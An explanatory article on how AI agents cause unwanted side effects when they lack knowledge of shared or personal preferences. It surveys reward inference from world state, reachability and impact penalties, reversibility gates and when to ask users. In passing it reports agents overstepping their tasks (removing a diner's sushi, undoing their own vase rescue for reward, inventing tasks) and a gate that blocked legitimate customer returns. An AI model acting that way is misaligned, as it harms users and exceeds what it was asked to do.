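# Near-universal and idiosyncratic preferences as sources of unforeseen AI side effects

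## Two kinds of preference a helpful machine can miss

An AI agent is a program or robot that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision. As it works, it also changes things nobody asked it to change. A cleaning robot moves chairs, and a program that sorts email creates folders. Most of these changes bother nobody. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, call the unwanted ones negative side effects. Even an agent built to be helpful can cause them because it lacks information about what people want left alone. The missing information may be about a preference that almost everyone shares, such as not wanting their dishes broken, or one that belongs to a single person.

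Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen before guests arrive, as ordered. While wiping the shelves, it reaches behind a stack of plates and knocks a serving dish to the floor, then sweeps up the pieces. On the worktop, it finds a small dented tin with no lid and a few buttons inside. The tin looks like clutter, so the robot throws it out, but it had belonged to the owner's grandmother.

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes but the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This includes harmless changes, such as sliding the toaster along to wipe under it. A side effect is negative if the people it affects would object. The dish is a clear example. The tin is a little harder to classify, because clearing away rubbish was part of the job and the robot took the tin for rubbish. But nobody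 told it to throw out that tin, and the owner did not mean the order to include it. A mistake about one person's preferences can therefore also be a mistake about what the task includes, and a robot that makes it will record the loss as part of the completed work.

The wish to keep the dish whole is near-universal because almost anyone in the owner's place would share it, and the robot's makers could have predicted it without meeting the owner. The wish to keep the tin is idiosyncratic because it depends on who the owner is, and most other people would have thrown the tin away. Group norms, which people share within a household, culture or trade but not outside it, fall between the two. For example, a family that keeps kosher keeps its meat and dairy dishes apart, but a robot trained in other people's kitchens may well stack them together.

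Software agents that manage files and accounts encounter both kinds of preference. Hardly anyone wants an assistant to tidy an inbox by emptying it, but only the user can say whether a folder called "misc" from 2014 can be deleted.

### Not knowing what will happen, and not knowing that anyone minds

The dish may have fallen because the robot did not predict that the shelf would tip, a mistake that a better model of shelves would fix. With the tin, the robot correctly predicted the consequence, that the tin would leave the house, but had no information that someone cared. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021), a review of research on the problem, makes the same distinction using a robot that scratches a wall. The robot may observe the scratch and still not try to avoid making another, because it has no information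 that scratches are undesirable.

This complicates any comparison between shared and personal preferences. Many broken dishes presumably result from clumsiness rather than a missed preference. The case comparable to the tin is one in which a robot predicts that the dish will fall but carries on because its instructions mention only clean shelves. AI safety researchers have long used a version of this case, in which a robot breaks a vase in its path. Klassen and colleagues quote Amodei and others, who wrote in 2016 that the designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

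Klassen and colleagues list six situations in which people leave constraints out of the goals they give a machine, and together these cover both kinds of preference. In two of them, the person giving the order is wrong about the facts, either not realising that the vase could break or relying on a model of the world that wrongly rules the damage out. Three concern vocabulary. The person may misunderstand what a term in the machine's model covers (how small must an object be to count as "small"?) or not know which terms the model has, or the model may have no term for the damage. In the last, an untrained user expects the machine to fill the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

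The missing term matters most for the tin. If a robot describes a kitchen only by shapes, positions and materials, with no feature like "belonged to someone's grandmother", it cannot represent the loss of the tin, so careful planning will not help it avoid that loss.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why an agent may not know its side effects in advance. First, side effects are inherently hard to identify ahead of time, so the agent's model often omits them. Second, the settings where people use a system differ from those where engineers trained and tested it, a mismatch known as distributional shift. The risk that a robot vacuum would catch the hair of someone lying on the floor, for instance, emerged only after the product reached Asia. Third, many side effects violate user preferences, which are hard to learn or encode precisely, especially where individuals and cultures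 differ. This third reason applies to both the scratched wall and the discarded tin, but it doesn't establish which of the two an agent is more likely to get wrong or which harms people more.

None of the three requires an agent with bad objectives. Self-driving cars in Boston once stopped in front of gulls that refused to move. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward startles a gull into leaving. Developers later added it.

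The review also sorts negative side effects by seven properties. The dish and the tin come out differently on most of them.

| Property | Range | The broken dish | The discarded tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Mild, unless someone steps on a shard | Trivial to a stranger, serious to the owner |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible, though a shop may sell another | Reversible until the rubbish lorry comes |
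| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable, by moving the plates first | Avoidable, by leaving the tin alone |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Possible in any home with crockery | Rare across homes, common in a home full of mementos |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Probabilistic: the arm sometimes slips | Deterministic: whatever the robot classes as clutter goes |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | The robot can see the pieces | The robot can see the tin go, but not that it matters |
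| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Does not | Does not, and even looks like progress |

Exclusivity probably explains why so few of these cases turn up in testing. A side effect that stops the job is easy to notice, but Saisubramanian and colleagues note that one that leaves the task intact is typically hard to identify at design time. They also conjecture that many side effects are moderately severe, bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to pull a product from the market. The dish and the tin would both fall in that range.

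### The same wish at two levels of description

Whether people share a preference depends a good deal on its wording. Nearly everyone would agree with "Do not throw away what I treasure", but only one person would hold the more specific preference "Do not throw away this tin".

The shared rule is a conditional: for any person *p* and any object *o*, if *p* treasures *o*, then *p* objects to *o* being thrown away. A robot can be certain of this rule and still bin the tin, because it can apply the rule only if it also knows that this person treasures this tin. The rule about dishes has the same form (if *o* is a sound dish, its owner objects to breaking it), but the robot can check with a camera whether something is a sound dish, and the answer does not change from one house to the next.

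In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers, from 75 countries, to a question about how a language model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. But people who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some asked for sourced claims, some for expert opinion, and some for unpopular views. The 49% may understate how many people want truthfulness, since someone writing only a few sentences could want it without mentioning it. The shortness of the answers doesn't explain the differences in meaning as easily.

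Groups can divide in the same way. In the Global AI Dialogues, an earlier study cited by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, participants broadly agreed that AI for education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. Kirk and colleagues (2023) write in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the values that AI developers most often name as common ground, are "only unobjectionable because they are abstract and not precisely defined".

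The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made the move to a higher level on purpose. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and they did it by changing what the tastes are for. In their model a household does not draw utility from the goods it buys. It maximises U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is a "commodity" that the household produces for itself:

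Zᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ, tᵢ, S, Yᵢ)

Here Xᵢ stands for purchased goods, tᵢ for the household's time, S for its members' skills and experience, and Yᵢ for any other inputs. In their leading example, someone who has heard a lot of good music gets more appreciation from each hour of listening, and so consumes more of it, without any change in taste.

On this scheme, the tin's owner and the stranger who would bin it could want the same thing, perhaps some continuing tie to dead relatives. The owner's years in that grandmother's kitchen have made the tin a good means to that end, but it is useless to the stranger. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much behaviour it helps to explain. The thesis may well be fruitful in economics, but it does little to help the robot at the worktop, because it only moves the difference between the two people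 from U to S, which the robot cannot see.

The owner wants to keep the tin because of their childhood, but the childhood is not part of what they want. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argued that some welfare economists had confused the cause of a preference with its object. They had worked with "extended" preferences, which range over a person's own characteristics as well as over goods, and had come to believe that everybody must have the same ones. By Broome's argument, it would be the same kind of mistake to build the childhood into the preference and conclude that everyone would want to keep the tin, given that childhood.

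It makes sense to classify preferences at the level of detail at which the agent has to act, which is a particular action on a particular object in a particular situation. A preference is near-universal if almost anyone who might own the object would want the same thing done in that situation, and idiosyncratic if the answer depends on who the owner is.

A robot that knows the general rule, that people treasure some shabby things, still has a reason to pause before throwing one away, even if it cannot tell which ones are treasured. Occasionally it can also find a clue in what the owner is doing. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026), a collection of test dilemmas for household robots, includes one in which a robot is clearing a storage area into bins for donation or disposal while the owner has paused over a box of personal mementos. The pause is evidence that the box matters, and the robot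 had no such evidence about the tin on the worktop.

### A simple view, and three meanings of "more harm"

This suggests a natural split in how an agent gets its knowledge of preferences, which we can call the simple view. Shared preferences come from the agent's prior, which is what it assumes about a person before it has any evidence about them. Its makers build the prior from data about people in general. The agent learns personal preferences by elicitation, which means asking the person or requesting examples or corrections.

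For near-universal preferences, Klassen and colleagues suggest general-purpose knowledge bases of typical human preferences and social norms, which planning software could use to fill out the goals that people state. For idiosyncratic ones, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, describe "personalized object knowledge", the facts and preferences that one user attaches to individual objects, such as whose a thing is and where it usually goes. Current vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can recognise a mug but cannot reliably tell from its looks that its owner drinks coffee from it, so a robot may serve the coffee in the wrong mug. Hu and colleagues conclude that robots have to learn such things through interaction with users. One of the objects in their study was a paper cup. A robot might need to learn whether the user wants it kept or discarded after use,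 since most people's answer is easy to guess but wrong for some users.

This view may be too simple, however, because an agent can learn some personal preferences without asking. Hu and colleagues themselves survey systems that infer ownership from who carries an object, or tidying rules from how someone has arranged a room before. User-specific details therefore divide into inferable information, which an agent can recover from a person's past behaviour, and ask-only information, which only the person can supply. The tin's importance is inferable if the owner opens it every Sunday, but probably ask-only if it has sat untouched for ten years. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that asking also has drawbacks, because user feedback takes considerable effort to collect and can arrive late or biased.

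A strong prior can also keep an agent from using what it has already learned. In *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested simulated household agents on requests that made sense only in light of earlier jobs for the same user. Some requests depended on what an object meant to the user, because they owned it, liked it, kept it as part of a collection or associated it with a past event, such as a grandmother's graduation gift. Others depended on the user's routines. In response to a request about playtime, the agent put the toys on the table in the TV room, where common sense might put them. Its stored memories already recorded that this user wanted them on the bench, so it didn't need to ask.

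Whether an agent does more harm by missing near-universal preferences or personal ones depends partly on how harm is measured. If the measure is the number of incidents, an agent without the shared preferences would do damage almost everywhere, because every home has things that nobody wants broken, but those are also the preferences its makers are best placed to supply in advance. If the measure is severity, a dish costs a few pounds and the tin has no replacement, but a fire or an emptied bank account also violates a near-universal preference and is far worse than the loss of a tin. Expected loss combines these two measures by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by its severity. A third measure is the harm that remains after the agent has learned what it can from general data, from watching its owner and from a tolerable number of questions. By that measure, losing the tin counts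 as harm from missing a personal preference only if the owner never handled it where the robot could see, never mentioned it, and was never asked a question about it that was worth the interruption.

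## Theory: what the state of a home reveals about its owner

A robot new to a home has not watched its owner do anything, but it can see the results of what the owner has done. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that these results are a neglected source of information. People have lived in the home and arranged it to suit themselves, so when the robot starts work, the home already meets many wishes that nobody thinks to mention.

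In one example, a woman named Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to walk into a fragile vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and relatively few ways of doing so would have left the vase intact. Since it is intact, she was probably avoiding it, most likely because she cares about it. The robot can't learn from the state of the room whether Alice likes walking on carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

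This argument relies only on what one person has done, or refrained from doing, with one object, not on what people in general want. In principle, then, one could use it to infer an unusual preference, such as treasuring a dented tin, as well as a common one, such as wanting a vase left whole.

### From one look at a room to a reward function

Shah and colleagues turned the argument into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Its output is a reward function, the numerical score that tells an agent how good each state of the world is. They write the score as a weighted sum:

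r(s; θ) = θᵀf(s)

Here f(s) lists the features of a state s, such as the number of broken vases, and θ holds one weight for each feature. A large negative weight on broken vases means Alice strongly dislikes them. The robot does not know the weights, so RLSP estimates them in four steps.

1. The robot observes a single state, s₀, which is the room as it stands when the robot starts work.
2. For a trial set of weights, the algorithm simulates how Alice would have behaved over the previous T time steps if those weights described her preferences. It does not assume that she is perfect. Her simulated choices are close to random when the options are about equally good for her, and she nearly always takes the best option when it is much better than the rest. In symbols, she takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a; θ) − V(s; θ)), where Q measures the reward she can expect after that action and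 V makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the simulated histories that end in the state the robot sees. The total, p(s₀ | θ), is the likelihood of the state given the reward function. If the trial weights make Alice indifferent to vases, many of her histories end in shards, and the likelihood of a room with a whole vase is low.
4. It adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the likelihood, and repeats until it has a good fit. A prior centred on zero keeps a weight small unless the state gives some reason to move it.

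The robot still has a task to carry out, so Shah and colleagues add the weights for the stated task, θ_spec, to the weights inferred for Alice, θ_Alice. This gives θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where λ sets how much the task counts. Without θ_spec the robot would usually stand still, because the algorithm assumes that Alice's preferences produced the present state and so tends to give that state a top score.

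RLSP also needs a hand-written list of features and a complete model of how actions change the room. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and present their work as a demonstration of the idea.

### Six small tests

The experiments compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot followed only the stated reward. Another was also penalized for any departure from the features it first observed. A third used relative reachability, which penalizes a robot for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. All the tests used gridworlds, which are tiny simulated floor plans where the robot moves one square at a time.

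| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
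| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because the train's position counted as a change and a broken train stays in one place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because no preference the owner might have had about it helped explain the state of the room.

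In the apple test the stated reward was zero, so the robot had no instructions. It saw trees and a basket with two apples. RLSP gave apples in the basket a positive weight, and the robot went to pick more. Shah and colleagues are not sure this is good, because a robot that finds tasks for itself may do those instead of the one it was given.

The batteries power the train, which stops if it goes ten steps without a new one. Alice began with two batteries, and when the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. The stated reward covers both reaching the purple door and keeping the train running in the easy version, but only reaching the door in the hard version. Because both penalties treat using a battery as damage, the robot let the train run down in the hard version under either penalty, whereas with RLSP it kept the train running.

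### What the owner never had occasion to do

In the last test, the vase is far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. RLSP gives broken vases a weight of nearly zero, so the robot walks straight through the vase. An intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if someone who didn't care would probably have broken it. Alice may have loved this vase, but none of her sensible routes went near it, so RLSP couldn't infer that from finding it intact.

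Suppose that an owner who doesn't care about a vase has a 1% chance of breaking it on any day, and an owner who does care never breaks it. After 100 days, the careless owner's vase has a 37% chance of being whole. Finding a vase whole at that point is therefore evidence that its owner cares about it, because this is 2.7 times as likely if they do. After a year, it is about 39 times as likely. If the vase stands where nobody walks, the daily chance of breaking it is zero, so a whole vase is equally likely whether or not the owner cares, no matter how much time has passed.

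Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern when they made RLSP assume that Alice had been in the room for longer than she had. As the assumed period grew, the unbroken vase became stronger evidence that she wanted it unbroken. The evidence that she wanted apples became weaker, because someone who wanted them very much would have picked more than two in a hundred time steps.

They also found a partial remedy. In the main tests, the algorithm knew where Alice had started. When they replaced that knowledge with a uniform prior, which treats every starting state as equally likely, the simulated histories included some in which Alice started at the purple door and had to go around the far-away vase. The robot then left the vase alone. This remedy relies on the algorithm considering opportunities to break the vase that Alice may never have had. In the ordinary vase room, the same uncertainty reduced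 the penalty on broken vases.

In practice, this need not matter much for a vase, because a robot whose makers have told it that people dislike broken vases does not have to infer that from Alice's floor plan. But if a preference is personal and the owner has never had occasion to show it, the robot cannot learn it from general knowledge or from the state of the home.

RLSP's success in the battery test hides a different weakness. One battery is gone and the train is running. Alice may have used the battery because she wanted the train to run, or she may dislike having batteries around and have put one in the train to get rid of it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the two preferences are nearly indistinguishable here, and RLSP infers both. This does no harm in the test, because putting the battery in the train satisfies both. In a house with a drawer of spare batteries and no train,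 a robot with the same weights might throw all the batteries away.

The simulated Alice chooses more or less as the algorithm assumes, but real people may not. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual assumption of a nearly optimal human as a big limitation when the person is still learning how to get what they want. They model a person whose choices improve over time, and prove that some methods can learn that person's preferences with guarantees, while in other cases no guarantee is possible. Someone who moved in last month is in this position, with the pans still wherever they put them on the first evening.

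### Larger worlds and real shelves

RLSP enumerates every possible past, which is feasible only in a gridworld. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the enumeration with sampling. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, predicting what the person just did and what state the world was in before. It then simulates forwards from those predicted pasts, using its current estimate of the person's preferences. If a vase is whole in the backward simulations but keeps getting broken in the forward ones, the algorithm raises the score for whole vases.

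Deep RLSP matched the original in every gridworld where the original had worked, but only with the hand-written features. Lindner and colleagues also tried it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. From one snapshot of a simulated "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, though it occasionally fell. Its advantage was smaller on simpler movements. When the task was to run backwards, a crude rule that rewarded any resemblance to the snapshot averaged 12,443, against 5,730 for Deep RLSP. The simulator tests were about how to move, so they do not show whether the method avoids side effects at that scale.

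Lindner and colleagues also explain that someone must supply the features or learn them from other data, because a single state holds too little information to show which features matter. An algorithm that had to derive its own features from that state might end up rewarding only that exact state, which would amount to an instruction to leave everything where it is, including the rubbish.

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much a glance at someone's shelves reveals. In the study, 72 online workers each made six arrangements of household objects in pictured pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. The researchers then removed some objects and tested whether software could put them back where that person had put them. A system given only the objects still on the shelves placed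 37% correctly, while one also given the person's other arrangements placed 59% correctly. Part of the gap may come from the software, since only the better system used a large language model, GPT-4. A GPT-4 system given one past arrangement but not the current shelf placed 44% correctly, and on well-filled shelves it made errors about as often as the system given only the current shelf.

No test so far has put a robot into a home where someone lives. Every test took place in a small simulated world, and the workers' shelves were on a screen. The tests also deal mostly with where things go, and mistakes of that kind, such as putting a jar on the wrong shelf, are easy to reverse.

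### Applying the method to a keepsake

None of these studies tested a keepsake, so we can only reason about what RLSP would infer from the grandmother's tin. The numbers here are again invented.

Suppose the owner has moved house three times since inheriting the tin and could have got rid of it each time. Someone who did not care about a lidless tin might pack it one time in four, and someone who treasured it might pack it 95% of the time. The chance that the tin survives all three moves is then 1.6% for the indifferent owner and 86% for the fond one, a factor of 55. If one shabby tin in a hundred is a keepsake, surviving the moves raises the probability that this one is from 1% to a little over a third. That is far from certain, but too high to justify throwing the tin away.

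Now suppose the tin has only been on the worktop since yesterday. An owner who does not care about it will leave it there on almost any day, because nobody has got round to tidying. The factor is therefore barely above 1, and the probability stays at about 1%.

Both tins look the same to a robot on its first morning, because s₀ contains only the present and the house moves are part of the history. The robot might reconstruct some of that history from clues, such as a tin fifty years older than the building, or from the owner's activity records if it has access to them. Otherwise it has to assume a history, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

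RLSP would probably overestimate how much people want their clutter, because its simulated owner chooses almost at random between options of equal value. An owner who is indifferent to the tin, and finds binning it no trouble, would therefore have binned it sooner or later. If the tin is still there after many simulated days, the algorithm infers that the owner wants it. But real people leave things lying about for years because clearing up is a bother. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Bob's room is messy only because he is too busy to clean it, and no algorithm could easily tell from the room how clean he would like it. A feature for the effort of tidying would correct the bias, but then the tin's presence on the worktop would again be almost no evidence of whether the owner wants it there.

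The choice of features also affects what the robot infers. If its list has an entry for "small old containers" but none for this tin, the forty jam jars the owner has thrown out over the years will outweigh the one tin the owner kept. A finer list avoids this but leaves the robot with less evidence about each item.

Lindner and colleagues point out that their model treats the state as one person's work, although in any realistic setting many people shape it. For example, a couple may keep a tin for a decade because each partner believes it belongs to the other.

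### Penalties on what nobody can undo

Change penalties avoid the whole business of guessing at the past. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task at every step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

where s in the penalty is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the world has departed from the baseline, and β sets how much that counts. Their measure is

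d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, and |S| is the number of possible states. The sum covers all states and counts only losses in reachability. Smashing a vase makes every state in which that vase is intact unreachable, so the penalty is large, and smashing a second vase adds to it. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, reaches its maximum with the first vase, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

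The baseline mattered as much as the measure. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the world with its starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, since eating is irreversible. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, some versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue a vase from a belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break as it would have anyway. The stepwise baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action, avoided both results in their gridworlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline to penalise negative side effects.

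Relative reachability works well for the tin. It penalizes throwing the tin out because the robot can't get it back once the rubbish lorry has left. The penalty applies even if the robot doesn't know why the owner would want to keep the tin.

But a used tea bag is as hard to get back as the tin. The robot throws an item out when the gain in task reward exceeds β times the loss of reachability. It took the tin for rubbish, so the gain is the same for both items, and the loss is about the same because each leaves the house for good. No value of β will therefore make the robot keep the tin and throw out the tea bag. With a low β it throws out both, and with a high β it keeps both, as it would if it treated every unknown feature as locked. Krakovna and colleagues use an omelette to show how the balance should work: the reward for making one justifies breaking eggs, while saving a few seconds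 does not justify walking through a vase. That works when the damage lies outside the task, but as far as the robot can tell, throwing out the tin is part of the task.

A version of the measure that ignores delay penalises only irreversible changes, so the robot could put the tin in a box in the garage without penalty. It would lead the robot to do the same with the tea bag. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most and learning those weights from human feedback. The robot could then distinguish the tin from the tea bag, but only after someone had told it about the tin.

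Software agents now face this problem in daily work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that blocks an agent's action unless it can find a sufficiently reliable sequence of steps to reverse it. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, with the largest gains for weaker models on the airline tasks. Scores usually fell on the shop tasks. With gpt-oss-120B, the shop score dropped from 0.455 to 0.213, and the gate blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 to exchange them. Customers often want returns and exchanges, which Kang and colleagues consider a plausible reason for the drop, although nobody labelled which of the blocked actions were legitimate. For one model on the airline tasks, a simplified gate that blocked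 almost every change did about as well as the full one. The gains may therefore come more from blocking actions than from identifying which ones are reversible.

An agent can copy files before changing them, which it can't do with tins. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring something exactly: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already have the power to write it back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backed-up private folder can meet all three. An email sent to the wrong person fails the third, whatever the agent deletes afterwards. Even restoring from a good copy can do damage. In the paper's tests, restoring a whole file from its saved version wiped out edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that checking whether an action is reversible doesn't replace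 judging how severe it is, since an action that someone can later put right may still do serious harm first.

### Impact on anyone, and impact on someone

Reachability treats all states alike, but people care about some states more than others. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a lot to commuters who are late and not at all to everyone else. The series that includes this essay distinguishes two kinds of impact. Objective impact matters to agents whatever their goals. An asteroid strike is bad for nearly anyone on the planet it hits, because they cannot pursue any goal if they are dead. Value impact matters only to agents with particular goals. If every pebble turned to obsidian, it would be a catastrophe for a creature that cared only about pebbles, but few humans would mind.

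A side effect can violate a near-universal preference and still be mostly value impact. Almost any owner would object to a broken dish, but the pebble collector would not, so its loss is mostly value impact, like the loss of the tin. Owners share this preference because of what humans happen to have in common. An emptied bank account is closer to objective impact, since money helps with most goals, including collecting pebbles.

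The distinction affects what a penalty can protect. Turner had earlier proposed a measure based on attainable utility in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). The version that Krakovna and colleagues tested takes a set of arbitrary reward functions and averages how much an action changes the agent's ability to score well on each. In their gridworlds it did about as well as relative reachability. But as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes, the futures this measure protects are the agent's own options. That suits a different worry, power-seeking, which Turner now describes, in a note added to the 2018 post, as the worst part of goal-directed agency. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extended version of the measure as one of five separate objectives for keeping an agent under human control. A household robot with such a penalty would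 have reason not to wreck its own charger or lock itself out of the kitchen. But unless one of the arbitrary reward functions happened to involve the tin, the robot would incur almost no penalty for throwing it away, because it can cook and clean just as well without the tin.

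## Theory: when to act, leave things alone or ask

A robot with a change penalty either acts or leaves things alone. If it can also ask the owner, it needs a rule for choosing among the three options.

Suppose a robot finds an object that looks like clutter. A share p of people in the owner's position would suffer a loss L if the robot discarded it, so discarding has an expected loss of pL. Leaving the object has an expected loss of c, because most owners wanted it gone. Asking has a loss of q in the owner's time and patience, and no further loss if the owner answers truthfully and the robot acts on the answer. The robot should take the option with the smallest of pL, c and q.

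*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early use of this kind of rule in LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook that estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment made from the email on the screen. Depending on that probability and the costs and benefits of acting, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking. Horvitz showed that acting and not acting are equally good at some threshold probability, which depends on the costs. For the robot, discarding and leaving are equally good when pL = c, so the threshold is c/L, and the robot has to be surer that an object is rubbish when the possible loss is greater.

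### A thousand homes

This example of the rule uses invented numbers. A robot that knows nothing about people's preferences goes into 1,000 homes and breaks one dish in each. In 99% of the homes the owner minds, and the loss is 20 each time. Each home also has 50 objects that look like clutter. Of these 50,000 objects, 0.2% are keepsakes, each worth 300 to its owner. Leaving an object in place is a loss of 1, and asking about it is a loss of 0.3.

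| What the robot does | Calculation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks one dish in every home | 1,000 × 99% × 20 | 19,800 |
| Discards every clutter-like object | 50,000 × 0.2% × 300 | 30,000 |
| Leaves every clutter-like object | 50,000 × 1 | 50,000 |
| Asks about every clutter-like object | 50,000 × 0.3 | 15,000 |
| Asks about the 10% that a cue flags, discards the rest | 5,000 × 0.3 + 10 × 300 | 4,500 |

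For a single object, the expected loss is 0.6 from discarding it, 1 from leaving it and 0.3 from asking, so the robot should ask. It does much better with a cue, such as an object's age, that flags 10% of the objects, including 90% of the keepsakes. Asking about the flagged objects results in a loss of 1,500. The robot discards the rest, which results in a loss of 3,000 from the ten keepsakes that the cue missed. Asking about those 45,000 objects would prevent that loss but add a much larger one of 13,500.

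With these numbers, a robot that knows nothing does more harm by discarding keepsakes than by breaking dishes. But the total harm is equal at a keepsake rate of 0.132%, and at 0.1% breaking dishes does more harm. Ranking the two kinds of ignorance therefore requires real data on how often people treasure shabby things and how much they mind losing them.

A good prior removes almost all of the dish loss, leaving only the few seconds it takes to move the plates first. General knowledge helps less with keepsakes. If the robot knows only that 0.2% of clutter-like objects are treasured, discarding one has a lower expected loss (0.6) than leaving it (1). A robot that can't ask will therefore throw the tin away, even though its prior is accurate.

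The totals also don't show who bears the loss. With the cue, the robot still throws out ten keepsakes, which belong to people whose keepsakes don't look valuable. An age cue, for example, repeatedly fails to protect someone who collects bus tickets from last summer's holiday. The total would be the same whether ten owners lost one thing each or one owner lost ten, so a policy can be the best on average and keep harming the same few people. The robot can limit this harm by estimating p separately for each person, though an owner has already lost something by the time a complaint changes the estimate. If one complaint raises the estimate for that owner's unflagged objects to 1%, discarding one has an expected loss of 3, compared with 0.3 for asking, so asking is clearly better.

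The rule simplifies the cost of leaving an object, which is c only if the owner wanted it gone. The expected cost is therefore (1 − p)c. The difference hardly matters when p is 0.2%, but it matters when most people would object. With the same L, c and q, the robot should discard an object if p is below 0.1%, ask if p is between 0.1% and 70%, and leave it without asking if p is higher. Similarly, a robot shouldn't ask whether it may break a dish, because almost everyone would object.

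People also give wrong answers, especially after many questions. If owners mistakenly approve the disposal of a keepsake a tenth of the time, the expected loss from asking about an object rises from 0.3 to 0.36. Asking is still better than discarding as long as they make this mistake less than half the time. Like p, the values of c, L and q differ between people. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that how far an agent should depart from its best plan to avoid side effects depends on the user's tolerance for them, which the agent also has to learn from the user.

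### What a question is worth

The same reasoning works when there are many possible questions and actions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected result of acting after the answer minus the expected result of acting now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the loss from asking. For one of the 50,000 objects, acting now means discarding it at an expected loss of 0.6, and a truthful answer brings that loss to zero. The question is therefore worth 0.6, which exceeds the 0.3 lost by asking, so the agent asks.

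A common alternative is to ask only when the agent's confidence falls below a fixed level, say 99%. The robot is 99.8% sure that any given clutter-like object is rubbish, so it would never ask, and it would throw out all 100 keepsakes. A fixed level ignores the size of the possible loss. Dong and colleagues tested this by having language models identify either an animal, with a reward of 1 for the right answer, or a patient's disease, with a reward of 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. In the diagnosis task, their method kept asking for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Across all their tests, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty, an agent that asked nothing scored 0, while theirs scored −0.96 because it still asked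 too many questions.

Some methods instead choose the query that will teach the agent most. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) learns a penalty for side effects this way, by requesting the type of feedback it expects to be most informative. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object that an answer can be very informative and still make no difference to the task. For example, a robot could learn a lot by asking about its owner's childhood without finding out whether to keep anything on the worktop. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a similar principle to test agents. For each fact that only the person knows, a program computes how much worse the agent's plan would be without it.

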